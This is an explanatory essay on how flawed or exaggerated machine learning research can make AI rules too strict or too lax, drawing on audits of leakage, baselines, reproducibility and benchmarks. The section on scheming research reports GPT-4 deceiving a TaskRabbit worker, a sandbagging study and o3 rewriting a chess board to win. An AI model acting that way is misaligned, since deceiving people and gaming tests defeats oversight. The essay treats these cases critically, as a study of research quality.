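# How flawed machine learning research affects AI policy: rules that are too strict or too lax

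## How flawed AI research can misdirect regulation

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task from data instead of following a programmer's rules. Most of what governments now regulate as AI, from hiring software to chatbots, uses it. Legislators and regulators rarely test these systems themselves. They rely on findings from university researchers, company laboratories, government institutes and campaign groups, which they receive directly or through newspapers, reports and hearings. If the research is wrong about what a system can do or the harm it causes, a law based on it may be wrong too.

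Flawed scholarship is research whose stated conclusions go beyond what its methods support, because of error, weak design or exaggerated wording. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, machine learning researchers Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) warned that it "threatens to mislead the public" and to hold back research, and they counted policymakers among the growing audience for technical papers. Fraud is the extreme case, but the faults they describe are mostly milder, and they admit to several of them in their own papers.

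Researchers overclaim when they say a system is more capable, safer or more dangerous than the evidence shows, and underclaim when they say it is less capable than the evidence shows.

### Two policy errors and two kinds of standard

A rule overshoots when it is stricter or broader than the actual risk warrants. It undershoots when it is laxer or narrower than that, or when a warranted rule is missing altogether. A single law can do both, by putting heavy duties on a harmless use and none on a harmful one. Because the standard is the actual risk and not what legislators believed when they voted, they can overshoot in good faith after carefully weighing bad evidence, or get a rule right by luck despite being careless. Nobody knows the actual risk at the time, and people who agree about its size may still disagree about how much of it to tolerate.

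People who argue about evidence and AI policy often confuse research standards, which a study must meet before it is published or believed, with evidentiary bars, which set how strong the evidence must be before a government acts. A government might reasonably set a low evidentiary bar and restrict a product on the strength of one small pilot study, if the possible harm is grave and the restriction imposes little burden. The researchers still should not present their result as proof, and a high research standard would only require them to label it as a pilot.

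The value of information connects the demand for more rigorous research with the demand that legislators wait for it. The term means how much a decision is expected to improve if a further study is done first. A study that could not change the decision has no such value, however rigorous it is. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, separate the two demands fairly well. They want governments to require stricter methods of AI research, or "at least research used for policy", but they also accept that governments have to react to AI as it develops, so they do not ask legislators to wait.

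### From paper to rule

In a hypothetical study, a team tests whether a chatbot helps untrained people with a hazardous laboratory procedure. The team gives the chatbot to thirty volunteers, asks each for a written plan, and judges that eighteen of the plans would work. A legislator needs to know the uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance. The team cannot calculate it because the study has no control group, meaning participants who do the same task without the chatbot. If seventeen of thirty other volunteers had produced workable plans with a web search, the uplift would be one plan in thirty, or about three percentage points. Uplift matters because the policy question is usually about marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

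The study also has weak construct validity, meaning that its test may not measure the ability it is said to measure. Writing a plan is different from carrying it out in a laboratory. If the team nevertheless titles its paper as a finding that chatbots enable novices to perform the procedure, the title leaves out both this difference and the missing comparison.

Journalists and advocacy groups are the next readers. They have less space and different aims, and the easiest details for them to cut are the sample size, the model version and the authors' hedges. Careful authors cannot prevent this. Lipton and Steinhardt point to a 2015 paper that limited its claim of better-than-human accuracy to ImageNet, a fixed collection of labelled photographs. Popular articles still described image classifiers as "surpassing human abilities" in general. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions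 in Imagined Futures*, adds that many journalists lack the training to judge a technical description even when it is exact.

When a bill draws on a research claim, the main danger is that the claim's scope changes. A law must define what it regulates, so a finding from a hypothetical study of one chatbot and thirty volunteers may become a duty on every model trained with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold), even though the study found nothing about computation. Degrees of confidence also disappear, since a provision either applies to a company or does not.

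After a bill is drafted, amendments, lobbying and compromise can move it away from the evidence behind it, however good that evidence is. For example, according to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024), the first draft of the European Union's AI Act treated software that infers emotions from faces or other bodily signals mainly as a matter of notifying users and protecting their data. Campaigners objected that the practice had little or no scientific basis. The final act banned it in workplaces and schools but exempted uses for detecting and investigating crime, even though the scientific objection applies there too. The exemption came out of political bargaining, and better research might not have removed it.

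The exaggeration that misdirects regulation need not begin with a paper. Thais describes how researchers, funders, the media, the public and regulators all influence one another. Investors reward novelty on short timelines, which encourages researchers to exaggerate. The media repeat the exaggeration, and public expectations then shape which projects attract money. On this account, a scientist may pick up an inflated idea from the newspapers and repeat it to the public with a citation. Thais argues from examples and does not measure how much exaggeration each group adds, so reformers cannot use the account to judge whether stricter journals would do more good than better reporting.

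### Lipton and Steinhardt's four patterns

Lipton and Steinhardt focus on how the problem begins in research papers. Their first complaint is that authors present speculation as explanation. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train by rescaling the signals passing between layers. They attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in what each layer receives as the layers before it change. They never specified how to measure that drift, yet another team soon called the explanation "well-known". Later work suggests the explanation may be wrong, although the technique works. Lipton and Steinhardt do not want researchers to stop speculating. They praise a paper on a different technique, dropout, that compares it at length to sexual reproduction but only in a section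 headed "Motivation".

The second pattern is a failure to identify what caused an improvement. Researchers often change several things at once and report only that the new system beats the old one. An ablation study, which removes one component at a time and measures how much performance drops, would show which change mattered. Without one, readers may credit the wrong change. When Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom re-examined a series of language models in 2018, they found that gains attributed to new architectures came from better tuning of the settings that researchers choose before training. With equal tuning, a design hardly changed since 1997 performed best. An apparent gain can also be false because of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches a model during training and makes it look more accurate than it is.

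Lipton and Steinhardt discuss this pattern as a problem for science, but it also matters for rules that use one input as a proxy for capability. A legislator who sets a compute threshold assumes that more computation means a more capable model. If the literature credits size with gains that came from tuning, the threshold will apply to the wrong models.

Their third pattern is "mathiness", the economist Paul Romer's term for using mathematics to impress or obscure. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the paper mainly addressed. Other researchers later found the proof incorrect, although Adam performed well in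 practice. Such a theorem presumably harms policy indirectly. Few officials will read it, but it can help a weak paper through peer review, and an official may take publication as a guarantee that the paper is sound.

Misuse of language is the last of the four problems and the one most likely to reach legislators intact, because a term is easier to repeat than a method. Researchers give technical tasks names that have everyday meanings. "Reading comprehension", for example, came to mean accuracy on particular collections of questions. When Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning examined one of these collections in 2016, they found that 73 percent of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2 percent required several. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. Comparisons with people mislead in a similar way. A 2017 paper reported "dermatologist-level" classification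 of skin cancer, but the classifier had shown low error only on test images from the same source as its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to assess any patient who comes in.

Researchers also reuse words that already have a precise meaning, and they use what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which have several meanings at once. Lipton and Steinhardt's examples include "interpretability" and "bias", both of which now appear regularly in AI policy.

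None of this shows how common the patterns are. Measuring that would require auditing a systematic sample of the literature. Lipton and Steinhardt picked their examples by hand, favoring established researchers to avoid embarrassing students, and they acknowledge that they are speculating when they suggest the patterns are becoming more common.

### Their two examples from policy

Lipton and Steinhardt describe two cases in which careless scholarship affected policy or public debate. In one, which concerns fairness, computer scientists have borrowed terms from discrimination law, such as "disparate impact", the American doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. They use these terms for simple statistics, such as whether a program approves the same share of applicants from two groups. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, this leaves policymakers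 "misinformed about the ease of incorporating ethical desiderata" into machine learning.

Hiring software that passes 30 percent of men and 30 percent of women satisfies a fairness statistic based on equal pass rates, but it could do so by choosing at random. A court hearing a disparate-impact claim may also ask whether the selection method predicts job performance, which equal pass rates do not show. A regulator who accepted the statistic as a substitute for the legal test would set rules that are too lax.

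Lipton and Steinhardt do not name a policymaker who made this mistake or a rule that contains it. Sharma describes a possible example but does not connect it to terminology. In Sharma's reading, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on disparate impact in AI hiring tools dealt only with bias and did not address whether the tools predict what they are supposed to predict. The agency may have left this out because the statistical sense of fairness had displaced the legal one, or because its main job is to enforce laws against discrimination.

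The other case is better known but less well supported. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that the European Parliament had "passed a report considering regulations to apply" if robots became self-aware, and they thought it likely that human-like language in peer-reviewed papers was partly to blame. The wording about self-awareness comes from a draft, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), which the rapporteur Mady Delvaux presented to the legal affairs committee in May 2016. One recital says that "until such time, if ever," as robots become self-aware, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are addressed to the people who design, produce and operate them. The recital proposes no regulation for self-aware machines, so Lipton and Steinhardt's description changed its meaning. The reference to self-awareness is also missing from the corresponding recital of the resolution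 that members adopted in February 2017, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

A more substantial idea did survive into the final text. In the resolution, which had no force as law, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study six options for dealing with damage caused by robots. The last was to give the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage. Parliament also noted that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human.

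In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose the idea. They thought the Parliament's view of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (Euronews, 2018). The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quoted their complaint of an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of robots. This supports Lipton and Steinhardt's view that the picture of the technology was inflated, but the experts blamed science fiction and the press rather than academic language. The text of the resolution also suggests influences other than machine learning research. Its first recital mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek, while its formal list of background documents includes a parliamentary study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems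 and no machine learning paper. Academic language may have helped create the atmosphere in which members drafted the resolution, but nobody has shown that it did.

The press exaggerated what the European Parliament was considering. When news media reported in 2016 that the EU might make robots persons with rights, the Oxford Martin School (2016) published a comment that called the actual document "far more sedate" and noted that it was a draft report, not a bill. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) likewise criticized most coverage for leading with personhood and passing over the rest, including a proposed code of ethics for robot designers.

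### Underclaiming

Lipton and Steinhardt worry mainly about inflated claims. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, had overcorrected for hype and were understating what their best systems could do.

Bowman's main example is a sound 2017 result by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool systems that answered questions about it. The best system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, but papers continued to cite the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Other papers also lagged behind current models. Bowman drew ten at random from those analysing language models at a major 2021 conference, and none examined a model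 released after the summer of 2019. A reader of that literature would have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

Test design can produce the same effect. Some researchers build a test only from questions that a chosen model gets wrong. That model necessarily scores zero, and similar models do badly, whatever their general ability. Bowman notes that one could even build such a test on which a careful human scores zero, because people disagree about some answers. These tests help researchers find weaknesses, but a low score on one is weak evidence of how often a system fails in ordinary use.

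Bowman argues that understating what AI systems can do can make regulation too lax in two ways. First, researchers can lose credibility. Suppose they try to discourage a company from deploying a biased system by insisting that it does not understand language. The company can see that the system does its job, so it has "little reason to trust" the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system harms people. Second, if experts deny that systems are improving, officials will see no need to plan for more capable ones, and outsiders will be hard to persuade when a warning finally comes.

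Both steps are plausible, but Bowman tests neither. The paper documents misleading citations among researchers, but it gives no example of a company that ignored a warning for this reason or a government that failed to plan. Bowman's practical suggestion is modest and does not depend on either step. He recommends that anyone who reports that a model failed state what kind of model it was, whether it is well behind the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

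### Criticism that feeds hype

Critics can also err by believing a company's marketing. Lee Vinsel, whom Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* introduces as a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. Such critics accept the maker's claims about what the product can do, but call those abilities terrifying instead of wonderful.

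Sharma applies the idea to emotion recognition. In 2021 the US senator Jeff Merkley expressed concern that such systems could help governments pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma reasons that this fear might lead to a ban on police using the software at protests. Such a ban would leave job applicants and suspects in ordinary investigations exposed to software that misreads them, and legislators who passed it would be endorsing the manufacturers' claim that the software can read emotions. Sharma wants critics to argue instead that the software does not work.

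That advice is hard to reconcile with Bowman's. Sharma classes emotion recognition as "Impossible AI", meaning systems that are said to do what no AI could ever do, and concedes that the classification is contentious. Many researchers think the obstacles can be overcome. If they are right about some use, calling that use impossible would be underclaiming and would lead to the loss of credibility that Bowman predicts. The two positions are compatible only where someone has tested the particular system for the particular use, and critics should then base what they say about it on the results.

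### Signal, noise and regulatory capture

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams consider the whole body of research that officials face rather than single papers. They define a field's signal-to-noise ratio as the number of papers with genuine, reproducible insights compared with the number whose findings do not hold up. They call a finding reproducible if a different team reaches it using a modified method or different data.

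They argue that poor research methods and ineffective policy reinforce each other. Policymakers do not require good methods, so the ratio falls. A low ratio makes it harder for governance specialists to tell which capabilities and risks are real. Those specialists then give poor information to others, who press for ineffective policies that leave the methods unchanged. The proposed remedies are preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their predictions before running an experiment, larger samples, and the publication of negative results.

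The loop can also lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. An AI company knows more about its products than its regulator does. Published research should narrow that gap, but if officials cannot tell sound papers from unsound ones, the company's own account may be the clearest they have. This would probably favour lax rules, but capture can also make rules too strict, since a large company might welcome a rule that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

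The evidence for these claims is thin, as the authors partly acknowledge. Yearly publications in information and computing sciences rose 72 percent between 2019 and 2024, against 34 percent in economics, the next fastest-growing of the seven fields they compare. That category is much wider than AI, and rapid growth does not show that quality is falling. The authors call their chart of whole disciplines by speed and reproducibility "indicative", and they count conference papers that mention GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough proxy for replicability. They do not measure the ratio itself or its effect on any law.

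This reasoning also overlooks how officials and their advisers choose which papers to read. A low ratio of sound to flawed papers does little damage if advisers are good at picking the sound ones, but the damage could be much worse than the ratio suggests if they pick the most striking ones. Random errors would also mislead in all directions, so they would push policy one way only if something selected among them. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams identify one such filter: journals and authors prefer positive results, so failures go unreported and systems look better than they are.

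Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their example of a bad paper that did reach government from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that annual growth falls by about two percent when a country's external debt reaches 60 percent of its national income. Researchers who tried to replicate the work found missing data and calculation errors. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams relay the argument that the paper had by then supported austerity in Britain and a eurozone treaty with a 60 percent debt limit. But that limit goes back to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, eighteen years before the paper. Reinhart and Rogoff may have given politicians a welcome argument for a limit that already existed, which is a much weaker influence than causing the rule.

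### Why the direction of an exaggeration does not fix the direction of the error

Research that exaggerates what an AI system can do can lead to either too much regulation or none. One official may see the inflated claim as evidence of a threat and impose overly strict rules, while another may take the same claim as a guarantee of quality and see no need for rules.

| Claim about capability | How officials take it | Policy error | Illustration |
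|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Alarm | Overshoot: a strict or broad rule | Unfounded fears of catastrophe lead to rules that stifle useful language technology (Bowman) |
| Too high | Trust | Undershoot: no rule | A hospital tool for detecting sepsis missed most cases, despite its maker's claims (Thais) |
| Too high | Alarm about one use | Undershoot elsewhere: a narrow ban | Police may not read emotions at protests, but employers may in interviews (Sharma) |
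| Too low | Dismissal | Undershoot: no preparation | Officials see no need to plan for more capable systems (Bowman) |
| Too low | Belief that the product is worthless | Overshoot: a ban on something useful | A regulator forbids a tool that in fact works (hypothetical) |

Only the sepsis row describes an actual event, while the others describe what could happen. Thais shows that the sepsis tool fell short of its claims, but not that a regulator held back because of those claims. The robotics resolution doesn't fit neatly into any row. Its critics thought it overrated robots, and alarm is supposed to lead to strict rules, but making a robot responsible for damage would have taken responsibility off its owner or manufacturer.

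The effect of an exaggerated claim probably depends on the legal setting as much as on the claim. Sharma describes American policymakers as slow to regulate new technology before several conspicuous failures, and European institutions as quicker to act and more willing to defer to experts. The same claim might therefore lead American policymakers to trust a technology and European institutions to pass a law about it. So nobody can tell from the number of exaggerated papers in a field whether its rules are too strict or too lax.

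### The links that still need evidence

The argument that flawed research misdirects regulation has several steps, and the works that make it support some steps far better than others. The best-supported step is that misleading claims exist and spread among researchers. Lipton and Steinhardt, and separately Bowman, quote such claims, name the papers that make them and show later authors repeating them. Neither work set out to estimate what share of the literature is affected, so that question remains open on this evidence.

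People have mostly asserted, rather than shown, that claims from flawed research reach policy documents. The one official text that Lipton and Steinhardt cite draws openly on fiction. To settle the question, someone would need to trace the citations in laws and government reports back to the original studies and check what those studies found.

The evidence that bad papers change policy decisions is weaker still. A bill's sponsor may have chosen the policy first and then cited a bad paper to support it, as the history of the 60 percent debt limit suggests. An experiment could test whether research changes decisions by giving different research, at random, to comparable groups of officials and recording what they then decide. None of the research discussed above includes such an experiment.

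A rule based on a flawed paper is not necessarily a bad rule. To show that it is too strict or too lax, someone has to measure the risk properly afterwards, with a control group if the question is one of uplift, and compare the result with what the law requires. The conclusion that flawed research misdirected a rule depends on every link between the two holding. If there were four independent links, each holding in 70% of cases, all four would hold in about a quarter of cases. Across enough papers and legislation, that could still produce many misdirected rules, but it would not support the assumption that flawed research reliably leads to bad law.

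## Audits of how often AI research is flawed

Auditors try to estimate how common weak machine learning papers are by collecting many papers under a stated rule, checking each for the same faults and counting. Lipton and Steinhardt's hand-picked examples cannot show this. Auditors' totals depend heavily on the faults they look for. They may find errors in almost every paper if they count misprinted equations, but in a third of the same papers if they count only main findings that fail on re-examination.

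### Data leakage and civil-war prediction

The broadest survey, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), covers sciences that use machine learning as a tool. It gathers 22 papers in which specialists described errors in their own fields. Together, these specialists found data leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. In a classic case, researchers use the whole dataset to choose the most predictive variables, and only then set part of it aside for testing. In one study of tissue samples, the same patients appeared in both the training and the test data, although the researchers claimed that their model would work on new patients. Another team trying to predict high blood pressure gave its model data on whether patients were taking drugs for the condition.

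Kapoor and Narayanan call the figure of 294 affected papers a lower bound, because fields use different words for the same mistake and most reviewers read papers without checking the code. The figure is also not an error rate, because they searched for reports of errors and would have missed any field with a clean record. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed how many papers some of the reviewers had examined. The affected share ranged from 11 of 58 papers in software engineering to all 17 in satellite imaging. The preprint also gave a higher total, 329, from fewer reviews, which suggests that counting affected papers involves some judgment.

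Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil war to see how leakage affects conclusions. Political scientists had begun to replace logistic regression, a decades-old method that weights each factor and adds up the results, with more complex models such as random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. Some reported near-perfect predictions. From 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan kept the 12 that predicted civil war with a model tested on separate data and that shared all their code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in political science or international relations.

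Three of the errors involved imputation, or filling gaps in a dataset with estimates. If researchers estimate the missing values from the whole dataset, information from the test data leaks into the training data. One team did this, and two more misused a dataset that already contained imputed values. The remaining team included variables that stood in for the outcome.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models in three papers no longer outperformed logistic regression. In the fourth, the lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nine of the 12 papers also gave no indication of whether their reported differences could be due to chance. In one of them, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and the model's score of 0.85 was compatible with a true score anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.

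Four in 12 is a poor estimate for the whole field, because the sample excluded papers whose authors withheld their code. More importantly, Kapoor and Narayanan checked all 12 papers for errors, but an official who picked out the most impressive claims would have picked only wrong ones. According to the preprint, nobody could have caught these errors from the text of the papers alone.

### Weak baselines, an older case

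In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, physicists McGreivy and Hakim (2024) documented a similar pattern in research that had appeared by April 2023. They examined claims that machine learning solves the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. A fair comparison has to hold accuracy or running time equal, because a standard program can also run faster if it is less precise. It also needs an efficient standard program as the baseline, which is the existing method that a new one has to beat.

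Of 82 articles, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method, and 60 of those 76 (79 percent) broke at least one of these two rules. McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. In the most cited article, machine learning was still faster, but its speed-up fell from as much as a thousandfold to sevenfold.

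They also found signs that researchers were leaving out negative results. Of 232 abstracts that reported experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. A separate sample covered 60 articles that used a technique widely known to be slower than standard methods. Only 8 percent of their abstracts compared its speed with those methods, against 80 percent in the group that claimed to beat standard methods.

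McGreivy and Hakim graded the articles themselves, and their figures cover one area of physics, not today's language models. But the figures show how a literature can become too optimistic without fraud when researchers can choose their own comparisons and have good reason to prefer flattering ones.

### Mistakes and failed replications

More recent audits have used language models to read papers in bulk. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. The checker looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that contradicts a table. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper.

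Most of these mistakes were minor, but the checker found at least one that might change a result or its interpretation in 24 percent of the ICLR papers, 31 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 36 percent of the TMLR papers. One paper, for instance, overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. The average number of mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices cannot fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the checker checked only the first ten pages.

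Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. They also planted 90 errors in their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them. If the planted errors resemble natural ones, the real number of mistakes is probably higher than the checker's count.

For policy, a bigger problem is that Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore experimental design. A study of whether chatbots help with hazardous laboratory work could omit a control group and pass without a flag. AI systems also seem to be bad at noticing missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak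 did not count false alarms, so the test does not show how often these systems wrongly flag a sound paper.

A paper without any such mistakes may still report a result that nobody else can obtain. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, bring together earlier attempts to repeat published work:

| Who tried | What they did | Success |
|---|---|---|
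| Collberg and Proebsting | Tried to run the code of 601 computer science papers, without checking the results | 48% |
| Raff | Rebuilt the algorithms of 255 papers from scratch | 63% |
| Gundersen and others | Repeated papers that shared only their data | 33% (5 of 15) |
| Gundersen and others | Repeated papers that shared code and data | 86% (6 of 7) |

These rates compare well with those in psychology, where a well-known project replicated only 36 percent of 100 studies, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams. But the comparison favors AI, because AI researchers can often rerun an experiment on the original data, whereas the psychologists had to collect data from new people.

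Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible AI papers rose from 28 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. They had a language model check 56,800 papers from five conferences for signs of good documentation, then applied the success rates of Gundersen's team, without rerunning any papers. In 2024, 64 percent of experimental papers shared code and used open data, and another 27 percent used open data only. Applying success rates of 86 percent to the first group and 33 percent to the second gives 55 percent and 9 percent of papers, which add up to the 64 percent estimate.

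Researchers have certainly become more open, but the estimate of reproducibility depends on only 22 replications. Six successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate between about 49 and 97 percent. A reproducible result can also be wrong. All four of the faulty civil-war papers shared their code and data, and anyone who ran the code would have reproduced the data leakage. Sharing still helped, because it let Kapoor and Narayanan find the errors.

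### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Claims about language models usually rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The main worry is construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent offered evidence of construct validity.

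Just 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a model that scores two points higher is better or scored higher by chance. *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, criticizes researchers for treating small gains in average scores as proof of clear superiority and calling their systems "state-of-the-art".

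These percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The faults can make scores too high or too low. Bean and colleagues note that a mathematics exam written for students without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's score may overstate how well it handles awkward ones. But 21 percent of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model can lose marks on these for a correct answer in the wrong format.

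Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of benchmarks with data instead of asking reviewers. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should tend to rank high on the other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed only weakly. Rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well across the two labels as within each, so these benchmarks may not be measuring separate abilities.

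Their most useful example for regulators is BBQ, a popular test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. A company could therefore present an improvement in reasoning as a reduction in bias without intending to mislead anyone. A regulator who relied on the score might then fail to address a real problem.

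Desai and colleagues interpret the weak agreement among safety tests cautiously. "Bias" may cover several different things that need not vary together, in which case each test could be sound and only the shared label misleading. This would still be a difficulty for legislators, because a law requiring companies to test for bias would have to specify which kind.

### Three questions for checking a claim

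A policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) offers officials a way to check such claims without repeating the research. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

They apply the questions to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65 percent of them right. Salaudeen and colleagues think a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, because that is what the benchmark tests. They want more evidence for the claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences, because the benchmark leaves out fields such as medicine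 and engineering and has no open-ended questions.

Developers have also cited GPQA as evidence of general graduate-level reasoning, a claim Salaudeen and colleagues find largely unsupported. To support it, a developer would have to show, among other things, that GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams and on reasoning tasks outside science.

The three questions separate the quality of a test from the quality of an argument that relies on it. Salaudeen and colleagues do not object to GPQA itself. They say their grades are subjective, and another reader might be stricter or more lenient. A claim can also be true even if the test cited for it does not support it. If a model fails the third question on GPQA, that is a reason to look at other evidence of its reasoning, not to conclude that it cannot reason.

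### Exaggerated danger

Salaudeen and colleagues concentrate on claims about AI systems' abilities, but the same questions apply to claims about their dangers. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised similar questions about research on "scheming", where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

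Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language produced famous anecdotes, such as Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim, and that many of Nim's longer "sentences" could be explained as repeated begging for food.

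Summerfield and colleagues see some of the same weaknesses in work on scheming. They object to its reliance on anecdotes. Their main example is OpenAI's report that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

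They also criticise missing or unsuitable control conditions. In a well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and compared it with a model told to answer correctly. The first model did worse, as expected of a system that follows instructions, so the result is weak evidence that models hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

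Summerfield and colleagues also complain that researchers have not agreed on what would count as scheming, and that many build dramatic scenarios in which a model has conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. They propose testing the model with a mundane conflict, such as which dessert to recommend. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is little evidence that it wants to survive. Their last complaint is that papers describe the behaviour with words such as "pretending" or "willing", which suggest human intentions that the experiments did not establish.

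Summerfield and colleagues critique a selection of prominent papers and do not measure how often research is flawed. They say that not every criticism applies to each paper, and they accept some of the findings. For instance, they agree that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat at chess, since it attempted to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. They also consider scheming a serious possibility and want better experiments for that reason. Their paper dates from July 2025, so it cannot show how later models behave.

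### Results from outdated models

Another audit suggests an error in the other direction. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time, using an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model.

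Studying an old or cheap model is reasonable if the authors disclose it, but an estimated 52.5 percent of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Few papers included the details readers would need to correct for this. Only 18 percent of the papers available in full stated when the authors had run the test. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem step by step before answering, 21 percent stated whether that feature was on. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) had already noticed this habit in both psychology and machine learning. Authors imply that a finding holds widely but describe its scope too vaguely for anyone to refute it.

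The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of them. In the 746 scored papers with a stated date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. They also stress that a paper's distance from the best model doesn't measure how wrong its conclusions are. They did not rerun the tests, so they do not know how many conclusions would change. The delay hardly matters when a paper reports that a weak model can do something, because a stronger model can probably do it too. The risk is in papers that report a failure, since a clinician or legislator who reads that "AI" cannot diagnose a disease may be reading about a cheap model from two years earlier.

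### Which way the errors point

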